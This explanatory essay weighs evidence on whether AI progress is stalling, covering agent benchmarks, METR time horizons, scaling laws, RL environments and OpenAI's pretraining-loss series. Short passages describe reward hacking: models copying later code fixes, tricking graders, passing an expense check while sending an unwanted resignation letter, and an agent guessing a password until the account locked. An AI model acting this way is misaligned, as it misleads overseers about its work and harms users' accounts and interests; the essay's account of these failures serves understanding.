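# Is AI progress stalling? General advances and the fields where training data is scarce

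## What "stalling" could mean, and how AI models gain their skills

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data, then produce text, computer code or actions such as clicks in a web browser. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. An agent is a model that takes actions with tools over many steps. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether these systems' abilities are levelling off, still rising or speeding up. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because the abilities have grown so unevenly.

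In 2026 AI models solved problems in research mathematics, but agents still failed at ordinary errands. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. Each task came with a cluttered workspace (the median was 188 files), and some of the records contradicted each other. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. When it tried the same task three times, it passed all three only 48.8% of the time, which matters to anyone who wants to hand over a chore without checking the result.

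One task was to pick a restaurant for a dinner party. A saved listing showed a venue as open, but an email confirmed that someone had hired the whole place for that evening. Across all the models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. The rules also required the answer to name the files behind its reasoning, and 331 attempts failed only because they didn't do this. The pass rate therefore understates how often the models completed the errand itself. The grader, another language model, was also somewhat harsh. Human checkers who reviewed a sample of its decisions upheld 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. Failures on a task about freight bills were more serious, with 214 of 531 answers recommending a duplicate or incorrect payment.

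The puzzle predates these figures. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described systems whose abilities were rising very rapidly but which still could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

### Four claims in one word

People who say AI progress is stalling may mean that the best models have stopped improving, are improving more slowly than before, are improving only in some fields, or are improving without becoming more useful. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others without contradiction, and each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

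Evidence that the best models have stopped improving would come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The claim would be well supported if several successive models from the leading companies scored about the same on a range of benchmarks that still contained plenty of tasks the models failed. The failed tasks matter because a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that scores are so high that it no longer separates one model from another. Scores on a saturated benchmark stay flat even if the models keep improving. METR enlarged its own collection of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged set "nearly saturated".

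Differences in test setup also distort comparisons between models. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* treats a score as the joint result of the model, its settings, the scoring method and the harness, which is the software through which the model reads files and takes actions. In the tests by Koc and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in one harness and 53.2% in another. If two generations of models were tested in different harnesses, a gap of that size would look like a year's progress or decline.

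The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Once models score near the maximum on the easier tests, the index can still track progress using harder ones. However, a single score cannot show that a model improved a lot in one field and not at all in another.

The claim that models improve more slowly than before is about a rate, so it needs a scale on which equal steps mean something. The usual candidate is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lays out the procedure. People with the relevant expertise first do the tasks against the clock.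 The model then attempts the same tasks, and the evaluators fit a logistic curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log t

The numbers a and b come from the fit. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the t for which log t = a/b. At 80% the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, so log t = (a − 1.39)/b. The 80% horizon is therefore always shorter, by a factor that depends on how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen.

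A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon succeeds about half the time on average across two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours for a new hire than for someone who knows the code.

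With this measure, a slowdown would mean that the horizon takes longer to double each time. A series of models with horizons of one, two and three hours would be slowing by this standard, even though each gains an hour over the last. People who disagree about whether progress has slowed are sometimes looking at the same data on different scales.

They may also be looking at measurement noise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the upper end of an estimate is poorly constrained without tasks that the model fails. The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR revised its set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models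 were largely the same. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the revised set and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

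Testing whether models improve only in some fields requires following the same models across several fields over time, because a gap at a single date does not show whether the weaker field has stalled. Large differences in a model's ability between tasks that people find similarly hard are called jaggedness. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but that the two were rising at similar rates. A field can therefore be far behind and still be improving. Among the newer results on judgment, Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. That is a poor result, but a single measurement cannot show whether models are getting better at the task.

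The remaining claim, that models improve without becoming more useful, needs evidence from outside the benchmarks. Benchmark scores could be compared with measures of real work over the same period, such as success on the jobs employees bring to a model, finished products, or hours saved. The claim would hold if the scores rose while these measures stayed flat. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attempts such a comparison, with data on how AI performs in daily work inside OpenAI and Google.

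An AI agent can get much better at a task and still be too unreliable to trust with it. Lee (2025), in *ChatGPT Agent*, describes asking OpenAI's new agent in July 2025 to fill an online cart with 16 grocery items. A month earlier, its predecessor had managed 13, and only after he corrected its reading of the list. The new agent found 15, then stopped at a login page that its own security settings blocked. Lee thought it was dramatically better at grocery shopping but still not reliable enough to trust. Both judgments seem fair, but a benchmark that counted items would have measured only the improvement.

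A delayed release and a technical stall look the same to outsiders, who see only some months without a new best score. In a stall, a company trains a new model and finds it no better than the last. In a delayed release, the company has a better model but holds it back, perhaps because safety tests are unfinished or because it costs too much to run. Telling the two apart requires results from inside the companies or from evaluators they have given access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones the public can use, and argues that charts support different accounts of the pace depending on whether they include those models. Delays could also make progress look like a sudden burst if several held-back models came out together.

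### From predicting text to passing tests

Models acquire most of their skills in two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty.

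After a very large number of such adjustments, the model has learned grammar, facts and the conventions of computer code, because they all help it predict text. Nobody has to grade its predictions, since the text already contains the correct next word. But pretraining rewards likely continuations, and a likely continuation of a half-written program may well contain a bug.

The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Companies often add a step between pretraining and RL in which the model imitates good examples. Mishra, a researcher at Amazon's AGI Lab, explains in the talk *From RL to IRL* (2026) that every token gets a score in pretraining, whereas the basic form of RL scores the attempt as a whole. A score that a program can compute automatically is called a verifiable reward.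 Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for an Epoch AI newsletter, trace the present wave of RL training to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The model receives a snapshot of a software project in which some automated tests fail, along with an instruction to repair it. It opens files, searches for the cause, edits a few lines, perhaps runs the program and reads the error message, and eventually ends the attempt. The full record of these steps is called a trajectory. A grader then runs the tests that failed before and the tests that passed before, to check that the model fixed the bug without breaking anything else. The attempt scores 1 if all of these tests pass and 0 otherwise.

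A single score gives little information about what to change, so the model tries the same task many times, and its attempts differ because its choices are partly random. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average score is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above average and the failed ones 0.25 below. A common method called GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, here about 0.43, to get roughly +1.7 and −0.6. The training program then changes the weights to make the token choices in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The method is crude because a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the line that fixed the bug. Over many tasks, the effects of these detours tend to average out, while training continues to reinforce useful habits.

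A task's difficulty matters because if all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One described dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%.

### What an RL environment contains

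All this happens in a simulated workplace called an RL environment. It defines what the model can do, such as run code, click buttons or search documents, and contains whatever those actions affect, such as files, installed software or the state of an imitation website. The task, which consists of an instruction and a grader, is technically separate, but companies often build and sell it with the environment. For the bug fix, the environment is little more than an operating system, some tools and the project's files. Barber and Denain also describe a copy of Airbnb's website, with listings, prices and filters, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom place in a city for given dates. The grader for that task only checks the final answer, and most of the labour goes into building the website.

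The same package can be used to test a model or to train it. AI Engineer's *RL environments and simulators* distinguishes the learner, which updates the model, from the software that runs an attempt and the verifier that checks it. Without the learner, an attempt tests the model but does not train it. The errands of Koc and colleagues, for example, can be used either way because they were built in a standard format for RL environments.

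Graders range from a comparison of two strings to another model that works through a list of criteria. A model in training will exploit whatever the grader overlooks, which is called reward hacking. In a carelessly prepared software project, for instance, the model can look up later versions of the code and copy the fix. Mishra describes a related problem with office work, where an agent can pass the check for a task and still do it badly. If the check only confirms that an expense report was submitted, an agent would pass even if it also sent the chief executive an unwanted letter of resignation.

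The environment also has to include the nuisances of real work so that the model can practise dealing with them. In one of Mishra's early training runs, an agent entered an expense correctly, found that its login session had expired, and guessed at the password until the account locked. Training systems often restart a run when something like this goes wrong. Mishra's alternative is to leave the failure in place and let the agent learn to refresh the page, wait, or hand control back to the user.

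## The case that progress is slowing

Most of the well-known sceptics argue that something behind past improvements in AI is running out, though few claim that models have stopped improving. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Sara Hooker, who formerly led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argue that the gains from making models bigger are shrinking. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that the supply of human text is running out. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) how soon reinforcement learning would become too expensive to expand. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues instead that language models are the wrong kind of system to reach human-level intelligence, which could be true even if progress does not slow for years.

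### Diminishing returns to scale

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developers spend more compute on training it. A common way to write the relationship is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

L is the average penalty per token, which pretraining is meant to lower. C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. E is the irreducible error, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible error. A and α come from fitting the formula to real models.

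If α is 0.05, about what the OpenAI researchers found, then ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes ten times as much added compute and removes 11% of the remaining reducible error. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

This formula is the sceptics' best quantitative argument, but it does not predict a stall on its own. Returns were diminishing in the same way while language models went from writing coherent paragraphs to solving research problems in mathematics. The dispute is over how much a small reduction in error matters.

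LeCun has argued that models fail at long tasks because small errors accumulate. If a model has an independent chance e of going wrong at each step, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, that probability drops to one half after 69 steps. The same formula supports a counterargument, because cutting e to 0.1% extends the halfway point to 693 steps. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) cites a finding by Sinha and colleagues that shrinking improvements in single-step accuracy can still produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes.

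That reply is incomplete. If the error per step fell no faster than the reducible error in the example above, ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by about 12%, and doubling their length would take a million times the compute. Measured time horizons have doubled within months. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than larger training runs with the same methods, such as practice on real tasks, models that detect and correct their own mistakes, or better data.

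Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* points out that recent small models often beat older ones many times their size, so size and compute are poor guides to performance. She warns companies against relying on ever larger models for progress. Her argument also implies that progress has other sources, and Patel and Han (2026) measured two of them in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave the same performance with 12.0 times less compute, and newer recipes with 3.7 times less. Their training runs were tiny compared with commercial ones, so the exact ratios may not hold at commercial scale.

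Other sceptics compare results with spending. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) compares annual research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It reports that spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The comparison is weak because scores cannot exceed 100%. A model that climbs from 60% to 76% eliminates 40% of its errors, and one that climbs from 88% to 91.6% eliminates 30%, so the two improvements are much closer in size than they appear in points. MMLU was close to saturation by 2025, so it could hardly have registered a large advance.

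### The stock of human text

Pretraining depends on human-written text, which is in limited supply. The best-known estimate of that limit comes from *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. The 2022 version suggested that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. The 2024 version put the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projected that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In December 2024, Sutskever called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that pretraining as the field knew it would end. In late 2025 he described the years since 2020 as an age of scaling that was giving way to an age of research.

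The forecast period has now begun, but the limit is not a fixed number, because developers can reuse text several times, buy private data, generate synthetic text or filter their existing data more carefully. Patel and Han's data gains came partly from better filtering, which gets more out of the available text, and partly from broader scrapes of the web, which use it up.

Outsiders could not tell whether the limit had begun to take effect, because the leading companies kept their pretraining results private. That changed in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a series of measurements going back to 2022 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The measure is log-perplexity, the average pretraining penalty per token, calculated on text from OpenAI's own codebase that the company withheld from training.

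GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, was the first to produce results in mathematics that OpenAI considers groundbreaking. These scores mean that the three models gave the correct token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Small differences per token multiply over a passage, so a model that scores 0.76 gives the correct text of a 100-token passage a probability about three million times higher than a model that scores 0.91 does.

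Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity scores, leaving out one internal model. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. The years before the break look much like the plateau that sceptics described. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes how little GPT-5.2's score differed from that of GPT-4, almost three years earlier, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. If a shortage of text had caused the plateau, it is hard to see why the shortage would have eased in 2026.

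The series has weaknesses, some of which directly affect the text argument. The test text is code, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models predict other human writing. A company that put more code into its training mix would improve on this test without finding any new prose. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) treats the chart as support for the claim in his title but would like to see it redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Plotting the scores against dates cannot show whether OpenAI got more from each unit of compute or used far more compute, and only the first would be evidence against diminishing returns.

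The measurements may also be inaccurate. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions, so an uncorrected switch to longer tokens would raise later scores and hide some progress before 2026. The ratio of seven would then be too high, although the switch could not explain a fall among later models that share a tokenizer. According to thezvi, Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but adds that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Microsoft has since reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base on the same data with the same tokenizer, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This confirms that a second company can reach such scores, but a single model is not enough to establish a trend.

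Nobody knows the floor either (E in the formula above). If E were zero, the move from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 16% of the reducible error; if E were 0.5, it would have removed 37%. OpenAI expects the curve to flatten near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in ability. If so, the measure is hard to use as a test for stalling, because a flat curve could mean either that progress has stopped or that the model is close to perfect.

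What happens next depends mostly on what caused the acceleration. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI systems automating the work. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes a more modest explanation in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The journalist Stephanie Palazzolo had reported in *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* that OpenAI was struggling with pretraining while Google's Gemini 3 gained from it, so the flat stretch may have reflected one company's trouble. gw's explanation also implies that the steep stretch will not last. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 took roughly four years, and the average of about 0.06 a year may be a better guide to the long-run pace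 than either of the fitted lines.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

A company that raises RL from 1% to 50% of its training budget expands RL fifty-fold without spending anything extra. It cannot do this again, because no share can exceed 100%. If it kept pretraining spending at the new level and expanded RL by another factor of fifty, its total budget would have to grow 25.5 times. Sceptics infer that the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 came from a one-time shift of spending to RL.

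Ord estimated how much those increases improved performance. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plotted the score against the compute used for RL, and the other against inference compute, which the model uses while working on an answer. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for RL was half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so a gain that takes 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the RL compute. Data on o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, fitted the same rule.

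Ord then applied his rule to generations of models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last, and earlier estimates suggested that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. By Ord's rule, matching it through RL takes 1,000 squared, or a million, times more RL compute. He considers this plausible because RL extracts little information from each attempt, less than a ten-thousandth as much per operation as next-token prediction.

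Scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) was cheap at first because so little had been spent on it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL between o1 and o3 might have raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL and pretraining cost the same, a tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected room for perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ended. In his preprint *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he concludes that further gains of this kind would mostly require longer chains of reasoning, which would make each use of the model far more expensive.

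Ord's budget arithmetic is sound, but his estimates of how much compute a given improvement takes are rough. He read them off a few charts, mostly for a single kind of exam, and some of the charts had no numbers on the compute axis. He also assumes that RL methods will stay the same, whereas better methods and data made pretraining much more effective at a fixed budget. His conclusion that developers may have lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence relied on pretraining having stalled, which OpenAI's series now calls into question.

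Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the part about inference. One of its readers proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they complete. If it does, companies are paying more per hour of task length as the tasks get longer.

Even if the gain was one-time, progress need not stall. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that RL's rapid catch-up with pretraining moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. Progress would then return to its earlier pace.

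There is some evidence that RL caused the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the acceleration coincided with reasoning models and heavier RL. Only one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure was based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent RL training has not focused on. If the boost had then run out, progress should have slowed from late 2025, but METR's investigation at Anthropic found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. METR observed no strong diminishing returns, though thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this part.

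### Exponential or S-shaped growth

Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time. The standard S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, is σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x). When x is well below zero, it is almost identical to e^x, and when x is large, it flattens at 1. The turning point is at x = 0, halfway to the ceiling, where the gain per month stops rising and starts to fall. METR considered such a curve in its original paper on time horizons and placed the turning point far in the future. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that it had already passed.

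They used METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

where h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δ values set the timing and steepness. The best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

The gap between those errors is misleading, because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon and Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself. With horizons measured in minutes, missing a two-hour horizon by 20 minutes adds 400 to the total squared error, while overestimating a three-second horizon tenfold adds about 0.2. Ge and colleagues' fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models and very little on the early ones. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they judged the fit on the same data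 they used to make it.

Their more interesting model divides ability into two parts that multiply each other:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. Both follow S-curves. On this account, base models improved quickly and then levelled off as scaling became too expensive, but the addition of reasoning kept the overall curve rising. The fit put the turning point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues also proved more generally that if several technologies multiply each other and level off at evenly spaced times, total growth is exponential at first, slows as each one levels off, and stops after the last unless there are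 new breakthroughs.

Later results are strong evidence against the single curve. If the turning point came in June 2025, the number of hours gained per month should have fallen after that. According to Lee's account of METR's estimates, GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025, GPT-5.2 about six in December, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve in February 2026. The horizon therefore grew by about three hours in the first four months and about six in the next two. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is so noisy that the low end of its interval falls below the figure for GPT-5.2, but METR's chart had reached sixteen hours by May.

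The two-part model is harder to judge, because its projected plateau does not begin until the second half of 2026. Both its projection up to that point and METR's were already too low. A horizon that doubled every seven months from three hours in August 2025 would have been about five and a half hours by February 2026, less than half the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The supposed levelling-off of base models in late 2024 also fits poorly with OpenAI's pretraining scores for 2026. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly, although they had added harder tasks by then, so their results do not directly continue the old curve. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and METR's original forecast did turn out to be fragile, but because it was too low.

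Marcus accepts that the horizons have risen but disputes what this means. In May 2026, after METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, he argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the tasks come only from software development, and that much of the recent gain probably came from code interpreters, verification and other conventional software around the model. The first two objections limit what the chart can prove about usefulness, but they are not evidence of a slowdown. Marcus himself says that the chart for 80% success has the same general shape at a lower level. The third is a good objection to the belief that larger language models are enough by themselves, but a weaker one to the claim that AI systems are improving, since users benefit whichever component produces the gain.

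### Orion and GPT-5

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 and was not reliably better at coding. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Marcus wrote that the reports confirmed his predictions of diminishing returns, and Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

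The reports about Orion were largely accurate. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, an expensive model that many users found only modestly better, and soon withdrew it from its service for developers. But in December 2024, weeks after the first reports, OpenAI had announced o3, which scored far higher than earlier models in mathematics and coding because of RL and longer reasoning. In the pretraining series, by thezvi's reading, GPT-4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, which outsiders could not have known. The extra scale had made the model better at predicting text, but at the time RL was a cheaper way to get useful abilities.

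GPT-5 prompted the next round of criticism in August 2025. OpenAI had encouraged very high expectations, but many users saw the model as a small step. Marcus called it underwhelming, and an essay in *The New Yorker* asked whether AI might not get much better than this. The critics were again partly right, because the base models behind OpenAI's products had barely improved since GPT-4. But their forecast failed within months, as the horizon estimates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 show. When GPT-5.5 was released, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, also called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised significant improvements soon (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*). A company's promise is weak evidence, but the fall in log-perplexity and the results in mathematics confirmed this one.

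In both cases, critics correctly identified one source of improvement that had weakened, but wrongly assumed that nothing would replace it. Reasoning models made up for weak pretraining after Orion, and pretraining recovered after GPT-5. One company's disappointing release is therefore poor evidence that the whole field is stalling, particularly when competitors are still improving or the company has stronger unreleased models.

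Two failures are a very short record. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to estimate a probability from a few trials, gives a claim that has failed twice a one-in-four chance of being right the third time. Even that estimate assumes the two episodes were independent, though both were mainly about OpenAI and happened within a year. The record also fits the model of Ge and colleagues, in which each new technology hides the slowdown of the previous one until no replacement arrives. And if gw is right that OpenAI used up two years of stored-up research in a few months, part of what kept progress going in 2026 cannot be used again.

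## The case that progress is continuing or speeding up

People who think AI progress is continuing or speeding up rely on measurements that follow many models over several years. The results are mostly consistent in showing that the best models kept improving through 2026. They are less consistent on whether the pace rose, and nearly all of the measurements use tasks that a program can grade.

### Time horizons

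The time a task takes people is a useful scale because it predicts fairly well whether a model will complete the task. When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, the models available then completed almost every task that takes people less than 4 minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that take more than about 4 hours.

The horizon's growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. METR published these doubling times in January 2026, when it enlarged its set of tasks. The last column gives the newer figures as annual growth.

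| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth is faster when measured from a more recent starting point, as one would expect if progress had accelerated, but the choice of tasks explains part of this pattern. On the new tasks, the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the line steeper.

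METR's scale may explain another part of the apparent acceleration. Its formula assumes that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans always makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's assumption. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two steps look equal on METR's chart. In Lee's account, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024, so the best models were moving through this range at about the time the trend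 seemed to steepen.

The speed-up also appears in models released after the flat stretch. METR's January figures put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 60 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from nine months later, at 320 minutes. That is a doubling about every 113 days, compared with 196 days over the long run. Two noisy estimates are weak evidence for a trend, but they make it unlikely that the whole speed-up is an artefact of the scale.

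The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026, on LessWrong) includes this uncertainty in the calculation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

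The doubling time is more robust because many errors cancel out. If every human time is too low by the same factor, every horizon is too low by that factor, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves down without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. One such error would arise if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. In that case, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the trend would understate recent progress.

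The same reasoning answers part of Witkin's criticism, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Unusual testers would distort the number of hours on the chart much more than the rate at which the hours double. Witkin also objects that the tasks are contrived, and METR acknowledges that they involve no other agents and seldom require careful use of a limited resource or punish mistakes. This objection is more serious, because models could improve exponentially at such tasks but much more slowly at messier ones.

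A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's original estimates for that model: 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. The 80% horizon alone would have shown no clear progress in that release. In the formula for the fitted curve, these two figures give a b of about 0.58, which would put the 95% horizon at a little under two minutes. This estimate is only a rough guide because it extends the curve well beyond the usual range.

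Even the 50% horizon is poorly known for the newest models. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old tasks, but the new set, like the old one, had few tasks that were beyond the latest models. Marcus points out that the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% success. So the 80% horizon should remain measurable for longer.

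Cheating matters most near this ceiling. In January METR removed or changed some tasks because a model could easily trick the grader, but new models may find tricks that nobody anticipated. Suppose a model passes 16 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but five of those passes exploit a flaw in the grader. Its success rate is 52% if the evaluators count those five and 35% if they don't. A rate of 52% would suggest a horizon beyond eight hours and 35% a shorter one, so a handful of such decisions could look like several months of progress.

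Kinniment and colleagues raised this ceiling in November 2026 with much longer tasks, but still found that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the earlier chart had shown the horizon doubling every four months, and some abilities kept improving exponentially in the update. This is good evidence that the best models had not stopped improving by late 2026, since METR could have seen a plateau on the harder tasks. It is weaker evidence about small changes in pace, because the January revision had already shown how much a new set of tasks can alter the slope.

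### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α · (C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the previous section, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the available scores. No model has to take every test. Two models that share no benchmark are still comparable if other models connect them, in the same way that chess ratings compare players who have never met.

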